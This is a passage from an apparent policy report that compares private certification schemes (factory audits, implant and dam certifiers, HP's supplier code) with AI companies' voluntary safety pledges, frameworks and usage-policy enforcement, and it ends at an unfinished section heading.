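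So reputation did lead to some honest auditing in Gujarat, for clients who wanted it. The plants with the most to hide could still hire other auditors, and a reputation for honesty was valuable largely because a regulator with the power to punish was paying attention. Where there is no such regulator, a reputation for leniency may be more valuable.

A strong reputation doesn't guarantee honesty either. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American credit rating agencies had far more reputation to lose than a small audit firm in Surat, but they were paid by the issuers of the bonds they rated. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, whose ratings diverged more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no third-party audit market where someone other than the audited party hired the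 auditor, and AI companies now mostly choose their own outside evaluators too.

### Did courts make certifiers pay?

Legal liability could give certifiers a stronger reason to be careful than reputation does. AsiaGlobal Online notes that social auditors and the brands that hire them seldom face legal consequences for inaccurate results. Victims of two well-known disasters outside the clothing trade sought to hold the certifiers liable, with mixed results.

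European law let makers of breast implants choose and pay a private certifier. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose the German company TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system and repeatedly visited its factory with advance notice. PIP was filling most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before each visit. Inspectors from the French state regulator, alerted by a rise in ruptures, uncovered the fraud in March 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants. PIP went bankrupt, leaving the certifier as the only party with money, and a French court later sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

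Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the switch if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on any evidence that a device might not comply with the rules. The court left compensation to national law, and that June Germany's highest civil court rejected her claim.

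French courts took longer and reached the opposite conclusion. A court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that ruling in 2015, and France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021, eleven years after the discovery, appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris found the company negligent. PIP had deceived TÜV Rheinland, as the company maintained throughout, but the courts disagreed about how thoroughly a certifier has to check a manufacturer. The EU settled part of that question in a 2017 regulation that requires surprise visits to manufacturers at least once every five years.

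A dam holding mining waste collapsed at Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people. Its certifier had known it was weak. The mining company Vale owned the dam and had hired the Brazilian subsidiary of another German certifier, TÜV SÜD, to assess it. The subsidiary's engineers calculated a safety factor of 1.09 against a sudden loss of strength in the waste, well below the 1.3 that specialists recommended. One of them had worried in an email that Vale would press the firm to sign anyway. Prosecutors say that Vale had replaced another consultancy that refused to declare the dam stable. TÜV SÜD signed the stability declaration in 2018, a few months before the collapse.

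In January 2020 state prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, including five from TÜV SÜD. Vale agreed in February 2021 to pay 37.7 billion reais (about $7 billion) to settle with the authorities. TÜV SÜD was not part of that settlement and denied legal responsibility. The town and relatives of one of the dead sued it in Munich, where it has its headquarters. The court held its first hearing in September 2021, more than two and a half years after the collapse.

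## What separated schemes that worked from cosmetic ones?

A company can apply the same code in a dozen countries and get very different results in its suppliers' factories. Hewlett-Packard (HP) wrote a code for its suppliers in 2002 and two years later helped found a coalition that gave the electronics industry a common one. Like Nike, HP opened its audit records to researchers. The buyer and the code are the same throughout those records, so it is easier to see how much depends on a factory's location.

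### One buyer in twelve countries

Distelhorst, Locke and colleagues' *Production goes global, compliance stays local* draws on 484 audits of 261 factories from 2005 to January 2009. HP's own staff did most of the audits, checking 53 items. The main comparison covers the 137 factories that HP had audited at least twice. The paper treats China separately because its regulators were about as effective as those of Mexico, Thailand and other developing countries, but its people had far less freedom to organise.

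| | China | Other developing countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | 77 | 34 | 26 |
| Government effectiveness (World Bank rating, roughly −2.5 to 2.5) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Freedom to protest and organise (Freedom House score, out of 12) | 2.0 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| Labour items met at the latest audit | 54% | 84% | 94% |
| Health and safety items met | 44% | 73% | 71% |
| Environmental items met | 69% | 85% | 82% |

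The gap in labour compliance between China and the other developing countries was still 26 points after the researchers allowed for differences between factories. They looked at how often HP had audited a factory, whether its managers had taken HP's 40-day training course, how important a supplier it was and what it made. None of these reliably predicted compliance. Factories that HP audited more often scored slightly lower, if anything, probably because HP went back to the risky ones.

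Mexican factories may have scored higher because they were better to begin with, rather than because HP achieved more there. The change between the first and latest audits is a closer measure of the code's effect, although there was no unaudited group to compare it with. Labour scores rose by 16 points in the other developing countries, from about 68 to 84 per cent, and by 6 points in China, from about 48 to 54. If audits set a minimum that every factory had to reach, the Chinese factories should have improved more because they started lower, but they improved less.

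The researchers acknowledge that the other developing countries were also richer, with an average income per head of $9,800 against China's $5,100, and that three groups of countries are too few to separate the effect of income from the effect of freedom.

### A free press and protective laws

*Codes in Context* (Toffel, Short and Ouellet, 2014) makes a finer comparison using a much larger set of audits. One auditing company carried out these roughly 44,000 audits at 21,836 factories in 47 countries between 2004 and 2009. The study counted violations only in areas where the standard is the same everywhere, such as child labour, working hours and fire safety, which excluded the right to join a union. The average audit recorded 6.4 violations. The table shows how that number changed with an increase of one standard deviation in each factor, holding the others constant.

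| Factor | Change in violations per audit |
|---|---|
| Press freedom in the factory's country | −1.71 (27%) |
| Public concern for social causes in the buyer's country | −0.99 (16%) |
| Legal rights to unionise and strike in the factory's country | −0.41 (6%) |
| International labour treaties that the factory's country has ratified | −0.28 (4%), possibly chance |
| Income per head in the buyer's country | −0.17 (3%) |
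| International campaign groups per head in the factory's country | No reliable effect |

Press freedom stands out among the factors that separated schemes that worked from cosmetic ones. A likely reason is that a free press lets local reporters publish what they see and what local activists tell them, so buyers and officials are more likely to hear of breaches.

The result for the buyer's country is less certain than its size suggests. Most of the audits were for buyers in the United States, Germany and Canada, so the estimate rests largely on a comparison of three countries. The measure of public concern comes from six survey questions, most of them about the environment. The result may instead reflect some other difference between German and North American buyers.

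The effect of labour law also depends on how researchers measure it. *Reinforcing Regulatory Regimes* (Toffel, Short and Ouellet, 2013), an earlier version of the study, used an index of rules on contracts, overtime and dismissal. It found that strict law mattered only in combination with treaties, which were associated with a larger fall in violations where domestic law was strict. Press freedom had about the same effect in both versions.

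However, differences between countries account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in violations in the 2014 data. The rest is variation among audits within the same country, some of it because auditors differ. A buyer can therefore find a decent factory in a badly governed country if it looks for one and is willing to pay.

Even so, both sets of audits suggest that codes achieve least where no inspector, reporter or union protects people, which is where people most need a private safeguard. Toffel and colleagues studied only factories that already had a code, so they could not measure what the codes added. But in the 2013 version of their paper, they warn against assuming that one kind of regulation can replace another that has failed.

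### Guadalajara and Shenzhen

Case studies of HP's suppliers help explain the gap between China and the rest. In Guadalajara, the centre of Mexico's electronics industry, factories hired many assembly workers through employment agencies. *Complements or Substitutes?* (Locke, Rissing and Pal, 2013) describes one supplier whose agencies tested women for pregnancy before hiring them, and repeatedly hired and fired workers on 15-day contracts so that they never qualified for permanent employees' benefits.

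A local labour rights group, CEREAL, uncovered the 15-day contracts in 2006 by interviewing workers. HP had audited the factory a year earlier but apparently missed the contracts, perhaps because its code did not mention agency workers. When CEREAL reported them, HP pressured the supplier and the practice stopped.

CEREAL began with a campaign of public shaming. HP then pushed for a more cooperative arrangement, and CEREAL, the suppliers and the local industry association agreed on a procedure for complaints:

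1. The worker files a complaint with the court within two months, because the right to sue lapses after that, and also takes it to CEREAL.
2. CEREAL contacts the factory's personnel manager. If neither Mexican law nor the code forbids what happened, CEREAL tells the worker that the claim is invalid.
3. If the claim is justified, the employer pays what Mexican law prescribes.
4. If the two sides cannot agree, the case goes to the industry association or to court.

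A case took one to three months this way, compared with one to three years in court. By 2007 CEREAL had handled 237 cases, 78 per cent of which were settled through dialogue. More than 4,000 workers approached it in 2008 and 2009. In their latest checks, HP's auditors found no remaining violations involving agency workers at the Mexican factories in the study. Locke and colleagues did not interview assembly workers because they feared employers would punish the workers, so the evidence comes from managers, audit records and campaign groups.

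They call this substitution because a private procedure did work that Mexico's courts did badly, but it was only a partial substitute. Mexican law determined what each worker was owed, and the complaint on file at the court meant that a lawsuit remained a threat. Workers did sue in 47 of the 237 cases.

In the Czech Republic, HP's audits complemented the state. Since 2005 Czech law has entitled agency workers to pay and conditions comparable to those of permanent staff. Labour inspectors fined 810 organisations a total of 17.7 million crowns in 2006, and 2,196 organisations a total of 78.1 million in 2008. At one factory, HP's auditors found that agency workers were not getting the 25 per cent premium the law required for overtime. Agencies added up the hours by hand, so an official might never have checked them. Once the auditors had found the breach, the law gave the supplier a strong reason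 to correct it.

In Shenzhen, China, neither the state nor a group like CEREAL was there to help. Distelhorst and colleagues follow a factory there with about 2,000 workers, which they call Gamma. HP's first audit, in 2007, found eight major and 33 minor violations and noted that there was no union. Gamma responded by opening a branch of the official trade union federation, the only kind that China allows, chaired by a personnel manager. A year later, 6 per cent of the workforce had joined, and only three of the 16 workers the auditors interviewed knew that the union existed. The factory had stopped docking wages as a punishment but was now underpaying overtime. Its suggestion boxes had received no suggestions in six months.

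Chinese law limits overtime to 36 hours a month, but managers told the researchers that local labour bureaus had promised not to enforce the limit until overtime reached nearly three times that. Independent Hong Kong groups working with HP proposed a workers' hotline at two factories. One factory refused, and the other ran the hotline for ten months, during which its dormitories and its rules on resigning improved.

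Gamma's union is a clear case of cosmetic compliance, because the factory supplied what the auditors had found missing without giving workers a voice. Full compliance was rare, with only seven of the 276 suppliers in Locke and colleagues' data meeting every requirement of HP's code at their latest audit.

### Do private schemes help a weak state or delay it?

The Czech case suggests that private auditors can make a public inspectorate more effective. Amengual (2010), in *Complementary Labor Regulation*, makes a similar argument about the Dominican Republic, where state inspectors and foreign buyers' auditors did not coordinate but complemented each other because each was better at different tasks.

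According to Schrank's *Professionalization and Probity in a Patrimonial State* (2009), Dominican officials responded to foreign pressure, including labour standards that the United States attached to trade, by strengthening a system in which skilled inspectors use their own judgement. The government also rewrote its labour laws and revived its labour ministry. The private auditors were therefore working beside a state that had improved under pressure from another state, and they did not create its capacity.

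Amengual and Chirot (2016) argue in *Reinforcing the State*, a study of Indonesia, that international schemes can reinforce state regulation if they make public institutions more relevant. A brand may do this by telling its suppliers to obey the local minimum wage and accept the rulings of local labour courts, but it probably will not if it sends every dispute to its own hotline.

A voluntary scheme that works fairly well may delay regulation because it takes pressure off the government. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether such schemes reduce demand for regulation, using experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

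That last result is awkward for supporters of industry codes because universal membership, the usual answer to free riding, also makes a modest code most effective at heading off a law. A code that only some companies join may protect fewer people in the short run but preserve the demand for legislation.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an article in the *Review of Economic Studies*, presents a mathematical model of regulation, self-regulation and boycotts. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. Without an active regulator, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, which benefits the activists at the companies' expense. In a country without a regulator, companies' promises would therefore depend largely on whether an organised public cares about the harm. That public may live far from the harm, as when people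 boycott a clothing brand whose factories are thousands of miles away.

Kolben (2011), in *Transnational Labor Regulation and the Limits of Governance*, sets out the political objection that workers have little say in writing or applying private codes and depend on foreign shoppers to enforce what ought to be rights against their own government. Kolben draws on the sociologist Tim Bartley, who argued that campaigners, governments and companies shifted their effort towards private rules partly because other routes, such as labour clauses in trade law, were closed. In this account, private regulation was a political choice and was not inevitable. Bartley later found that local political and institutional conditions hindered certification in Indonesia, according to a summary of his work by Toffel and colleagues.

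HP's supplier code shows how a private rule can bypass the rights of the people it covers. It required suppliers to respect freedom of association "in accordance with local laws", but Chinese law denied workers independent unions, so a factory there could pass without allowing one. Of the repeatedly audited factories assessed on this item, 95 per cent complied at the latest audit, although more than half of all repeatedly audited factories were in China.

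Kolben would keep private codes but use them to build state capacity in the areas where the state is better placed to act. Whether a scheme does this seems the right test in any host state. The experiments on delay measured support for environmental laws, not whether legislators passed fewer of them, so they do not settle whether private codes delay regulation in host states. A private code may delay nothing where the government has neither the staff nor the wish to regulate, but it could still delay a law in the companies' home state. When American chocolate makers signed the cocoa protocol in 2001, the bill that went no further was in Washington.

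### Six conditions

In factories, forests, farms, clinics and chemical plants, six conditions seem to separate schemes that changed conduct from schemes that mainly produced paperwork. These conditions are inferred from a small number of cases, and the most successful schemes met several at once, so it is hard to tell which ones made them succeed. The list also cannot be tested on the same cases it was drawn from.

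A scheme may not need all six. Measurement, complaints and publication can each expose a breach, so one can sometimes make up for the lack of another. Consequences for a company that breaks the rules are harder to do without.

1. A breach costs the company something. Safety committees in Bangladesh became more active when 29 buyers could suspend a factory, while clinics in the SafeCare trial lost little by staying at a low level and treated patients no better. The counterexample is Responsible Care, which reduced accidents with almost no penalties, though accidents were already expensive for its members.

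2. The auditor does not depend on the company it audits. False reports in Gujarat fell by about 80 per cent when plants no longer chose or paid their auditors and other engineers repeated some of the readings. An auditor who works for the buyer may be independent enough. Distelhorst and colleagues compared the scores that HP's staff and outside firms gave to the same 29 factories. On labour, HP's staff gave 56 per cent and the outsiders 51, a difference that chance could explain, and on health and safety HP's staff gave the lower scores. As a counterexample, a few auditors under Gujarat's old system were honest although the plants paid them.

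3. Outsiders can measure the outcome. Brazil's soy traders could enforce their pact because satellites showed which fields had replaced forest. In the United States, public emissions data allowed researchers to discover that Responsible Care had not reduced pollution. Guadalajara is a counterexample, since no instrument detects an unfair dismissal and the procedure there worked because workers came forward. Measurement without a penalty also achieves little. Surveys tracked child labour on cocoa farms for a decade while it increased.

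4. The people affected can complain, and somebody has to answer. Workers told CEREAL about contracts that HP's auditors had missed. At Rana Plaza, workers saw the cracks and raised the alarm, but nobody with power over the building had to listen. Gamma's empty suggestion boxes show how easily a factory can install a complaints system that nobody uses. The Soy Moratorium and the Gujarat reform both worked without relying on complaints from victims, because satellites and air and water samples revealed the harm. Where a harm leaves no such trace, complaints may be the only way to find it.

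5. The results are public. The Accord's published inspection reports let a union or a rival buyer see which factory had missed a deadline. The link between press freedom and fewer violations fits this condition too. Gujarat is again the counterexample, since auditors there reported only to the plant and the pollution board. That was enough because the board itself could cut off a plant's electricity. Publication matters more when the people who can punish a company, such as its customers, are not the ones who receive the audit.

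6. Some state, at home or abroad, stands behind the rule. Courts in the brands' home countries could enforce arbitration awards under the Accord, CEREAL applied Mexican labour law, and the soy traders relied on public satellite data and land registers. Chile offers a partial counterexample, since pressure from American campaigners and retailers led timber companies there to reduce their clearing modestly before Parliament had passed a native forest law. A state can also turn against a private rule, as Mato Grosso did when it withdrew tax incentives from the soy traders and they abandoned their pact.

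## Have AI companies kept their voluntary promises?

Since 2023, AI companies have made most of their joint promises at meetings that governments or diplomats arranged. The first of four sets came in July 2023, when President Joe Biden's administration announced eight commitments by seven American companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the commitments would stay in effect until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

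| Pledge | Who signed | Main promises | If a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, rising to 16 by July 2024 | Test models before release, guard unreleased models against theft, publish reports on what models can and cannot do | No penalty, and no body to check |
| Munich accord on elections, February 2024 | 27 companies | Try to detect and address deceptive AI content about elections | No penalty; the pledge ran only to the end of 2024 |
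| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, with later additions | Publish a safety framework; hold back a model if its risks stay above the company's own limits | No penalty; a company that changes its approach must explain why in public |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10 companies and 6 governments at first | Disclose known risks, support outside testing "where appropriate", be able to shut models down | No penalty; national authorities are to set or recognise the standards and supervise them |

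The Paris Call is less than a month old, so it is too early to tell whether its signatories will keep their promises. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained the text was too weak.

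### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the first comprehensive check of the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each with wording from the original text. They searched what the 16 companies themselves had published by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused many of the disagreements.

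The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies about 40.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent, but the individual scores it reports average 17.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider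 threats.

Companies also did poorly on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, averaging 34 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with a government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images. But half of the companies got the points because they made no models that produce audio or images, so the promise did not apply to them.

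### What a disclosure score can show

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept the promise. A company that keeps its weights on isolated computers but publishes nothing about it would score 0, while one that publishes strict access rules that its engineers ignore would score 1.

Companies rarely broke a commitment by staying silent, since only one of the eight was a promise to report publicly. They also have a good reason to keep quiet about security, because describing their defences can help a thief. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so they had few weights to guard. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more without much risk.

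The scoring was also generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that undercut it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

The study also has no baseline. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' normal practices already fitted the commitments better. As with forest certificates, this selection bias means a high score may show only that a company promised what it was already doing.

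The score is still useful to an official who cannot demand a company's records, because it measures how much of a promise an outsider can begin to check, which was about half after 17 months.

### Taking the companies' word on elections

The Munich accord was a response to 2024's elections in more than 40 countries. Its commitments were soft, with companies "seeking to" detect deceptive content and "working toward" labelling it (Munich Security Conference, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, 2024). The accord did not cover models intended mainly for business customers.

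*Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, reviewed three occasions on which signatories could report their progress. About 85 per cent gave some information to Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Fewer than half sent an update to the accord's website, and only 12 of the 27 signatories answered the centre's questions. Across the three occasions, the companies addressed 66 per cent of their commitments on average. Six companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, responded every time.

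The centre accepted these reports without verifying them, and its summary table used each company's best rating from the three occasions. The review therefore measures how much companies were willing to say about their work, which is a weaker test than Wang and colleagues' search for published documents. Even so, some answers gave little detail. The social media platform X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific measures.

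There is no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of a major election in 2024, but that doesn't mean the accord worked, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. The Brennan Center wants signatories of future accords to pay into a common fund for independent audits, much like the central pool in the Gujarat experiment.

### Who has a safety framework

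The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the AI summit in France in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds at which the developer would consider a risk intolerable, such as when a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators for the newest independent scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026).

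| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Grade for framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | D− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |

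By June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, Mistral and Z.ai were 16 months late. This is the clearest breach in the record, since the promise had a deadline and anybody could check whether the document existed. Neither company faced a penalty. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which had not promised to publish such a document, had not done so either.

The grades measure more than whether companies kept their promises, since the reviewers also judged, for instance, whether a company had a credible plan for controlling AI that is more capable than people. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A less worried panel might have given higher grades, but the same two frameworks would still have been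 missing.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It argued that businesses using these models can add the controls they need, and that a few companies should not decide in private what is safe for everybody. This is a serious argument about who should set the rules, but it doesn't explain the missing framework, because the Seoul text does not exempt open-weight models.

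### Following a framework

It is much harder to tell whether a company follows its framework. Anthropic told the institute that it had put most of its framework into operation. The index lists Meta as having done the same, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still putting theirs into operation. The reviewers found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and that DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay outside testers.

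The reviewers also asked who could stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisory group. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a model without the executives' agreement. xAI had set thresholds but had no procedure linking them to release decisions, so crossing one would not necessarily affect a release.

Companies have also left gaps in what they report about their models and incidents. In the White House commitments, they promised to report on every significant new model that the pledge covered, including its limitations. Every company that Wang and colleagues scored had reported its model's capabilities, which also helps to sell the model, but even OpenAI, the top scorer, did not earn the point for reporting limitations. In the 2026 index, xAI had published no results on whether its model could do AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI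 and Google DeepMind had submitted reports under the G7's voluntary scheme for disclosing safety practices, but Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three are based in G7 countries.

Outside testing can also come late. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. No other company disclosed when its external tests took place relative to internal use, so OpenAI's disclosure exposed it to criticism that the others avoided. Scorecards that rely on disclosure can therefore discourage companies from disclosing more.

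OpenAI did better at reporting misuse. Between February 2024 and February 2026, it published nine reports on people who used its systems for influence campaigns, cyberattacks and other harmful purposes. But it told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Five months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI signed the Paris Call, in which developers commit to incident reporting and early warning.

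### Weaker promises to stop

The most demanding promise in Seoul was to not develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep its risks below the threshold. The reviewers found that four of the five companies with frameworks had since weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. Anthropic replaced its commitment with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's current framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind effectively dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta also retreated from its pledge. One reviewer thought Anthropic's change had undermined frameworks across the industry.

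In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But all three made it conditional on several well-funded companies, in the United States, China and elsewhere, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify. These conditions respond to the free-rider problem, since the danger remains if one company pauses and a rival builds a similar model. The position is reasonable, but it means that no company has to move first. The companies also did not define what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

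Whether the retreat broke the Seoul commitments depends on how one reads them. The promise to hold back a dangerous model has no exception for competition. However, AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also states that companies' approaches "may evolve", and this applies to the promise to hold models back. A company that rewrites its framework and publishes its reasons can therefore claim to have kept its word. If a company can revise a promise whenever it becomes expensive to keep, the promise offers little protection in the cases where people would want it.

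Nobody outside the company can veto a revision either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes how Anthropic revised its framework in May 2025 in ways that outside observers saw as a weakening, and how no external body could object or demand a justification. The paper rates the laboratories' commitments as failing on accountability, but this rating is one analyst's judgement.

Companies have sometimes held back. In 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos system, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, was too dangerous to release without tight restrictions. Safety frameworks are meant to produce such decisions, but this one also served the company's interests, because the likely victims included banks, software companies and the American government, all of which can punish a developer. When Anthropic released a successor with more safeguards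 in June, the US Commerce Department overruled its judgement about what was safe and ordered the model suspended within days on national security grounds.

### Staff who object

In mid-2024 OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and senior safety researchers left. The company did not have to answer to anyone for their departure.

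Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy by the summer of 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed parts of theirs, but the reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred a person from criticising the company. In the Paris Call, governments promise to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. These channels could help an engineer in London or Paris, whose government has signed, more than one in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

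### Promises to countries without a regulator

None of the four pledges gives a person in a country without a regulator a way to complain about a company or obtain compensation from it. The White House text is about protecting American society, security and the economy. It mentions bias and discrimination, but not the languages in which companies should test their models or the countries where people use those models.

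In Seoul, the companies agreed to consult their home governments on their thresholds, where appropriate, and to share with them details too sensitive to publish. Companies may also share information with other "trusted actors", which could include officials in Ghana or Bangladesh, but they don't have to include those officials. The pledge covers only the most advanced general-purpose models, so it would not protect traders from a customs system such as Publican AI unless the system used one of those models.

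The Munich accord mentions languages once, in a passage on how AI can help defenders work consistently across many of them. The signatories also promised to continue engaging with "a diverse set of global civil society organizations". They did not promise to label or remove deceptive content as quickly in Bangla as in English. The Brennan Center's review did not compare countries.

The Paris Call goes furthest. Its signatories want evaluation methods and results to be more accessible to countries in different regions, and governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. But clarifying the law is a task for governments, and this commitment does not cover small harms, such as a chatbot misinforming a patient or an importer being overcharged. Companies promise to comply strictly with safety standards set or recognised by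 "competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight. People in a country without such an authority depend on standards from another country's. Sierra Leone's is the only African government on the Dutch list.

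## Whom do AI usage policies protect in countries without a regulator?

The joint pledges give people in Accra or Dhaka little to rely on, but a developer's usage policy applies to its customers there too.

### What five companies forbid

The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, with Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers an open-weight model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) puts its rules in its terms of use.

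| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama 4) | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Banned | Banned, including predatory lending | Banned | Banned | Only the general ban on crime and illegal use |
| Surveillance | No profiling without authorisation; police and spy agencies need approval | No tracking without consent, facial recognition or predictive policing | No tracking without consent | No espionage; private data only as the law allows | No specific rule |
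| Elections | No campaigning or interference | No false voting information or fake candidates | No deceptive claims about democratic processes | Only the general ban on disinformation | Only the general ban on false information |
| Credit | A human must review high-stakes decisions | A qualified person must review; the borrower must learn that AI was involved | No harmful automated decisions without human supervision | No discrimination | A human must review |
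| Health | Human review; a licensed professional for tailored advice | Same as for credit | Same as for credit | No unlicensed practice | A human must review |
| Sexual images | No intimate content without consent | No sexually explicit content | No pornography or intimate images without consent | No specific rule on intimate images without consent; no sexual exploitation | No pornography |

All five companies forbid illegal uses, so a use that no specific rule mentions may still be prohibited. But this general ban covers only what is illegal where the customer works, and several specific rules also depend on local law. Google forbids the use of personal data or biometrics without "legally-required consent", which has little effect where no law requires consent. Meta lets Llama 4 users process information about people's health or identity if they have obtained the right to do so under applicable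 law, so this rule is also weakest where there is no data protection law.

Other rules do not depend on local law, and these are the ones that add protection in countries without a regulator. Anthropic treats everyone under 18 as a child regardless of jurisdiction, and its rules on reviewing credit and medical decisions apply even where the country requires no such review.

Most of the complaints procedures are for customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let users appeal restrictions on their accounts. People without an account can report a problem, and DeepSeek invites complaints from anyone who believes its service has infringed their rights. Meta gives an email address for reporting violations of its Llama policy. But none of the five policies sets a deadline for answering an outsider or offers compensation to people harmed by a customer.

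### From contract to ban

Enforcement usually takes several steps, though companies differ in the details.

1. The customer accepts a contract. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, for example, are an agreement between OpenAI and the customer that incorporates the usage policies.
2. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that the risks Meta trained its Llama 2 model to avoid correspond closely to the uses its policy banned. Some developers also run filters that block certain answers as people use the model.
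3. Automatic systems look for violations. Anthropic compares uploaded images with a database of known child abuse material and uses software that flags suspicious activity.
4. Staff investigate serious cases. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, leads also come from intelligence partners and public sources.
5. The company punishes the customer. Anthropic may warn, slow down, suspend or ban an account. Google notifies the customer and may restrict the account after repeated violations, as Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* explains.

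Business customers also have to make sure their own users follow the rules. Meta's August 2026 contract for its hosted models makes customers responsible for their users' compliance, according to a copy on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The Google (2025) policy for cloud customers likewise told them not to let their users break the rules. OpenAI now requires companies to get its approval before reselling direct access to its models, but companies that only build products on the models don't need this approval.

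Developers also decide where people may use their models. Anthropic bans customers from providing access in countries it does not support, and Meta has a geographic policy for its hosted models. These policies determine where a company does business, but they do not require it to test a model in a country's languages or keep staff there. Under its contract, Meta does not receive or determine the location of its customers' users. Customers have to do that themselves, so Meta may not know which countries' people its model is affecting.

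Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. It received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3 per cent of the appeals (Anthropic, 2026). Enforcement is large in scale, but the figures do not measure the share of violations it catches. The total also combines different offences, which can include using the service from an unsupported country, and is not broken down by country.

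In the same period Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse material. American law requires companies to report such material when they find it, so this private check feeds into a public system, but no comparable body receives reports of people wrongly refused a loan.

### What the misuse reports cover

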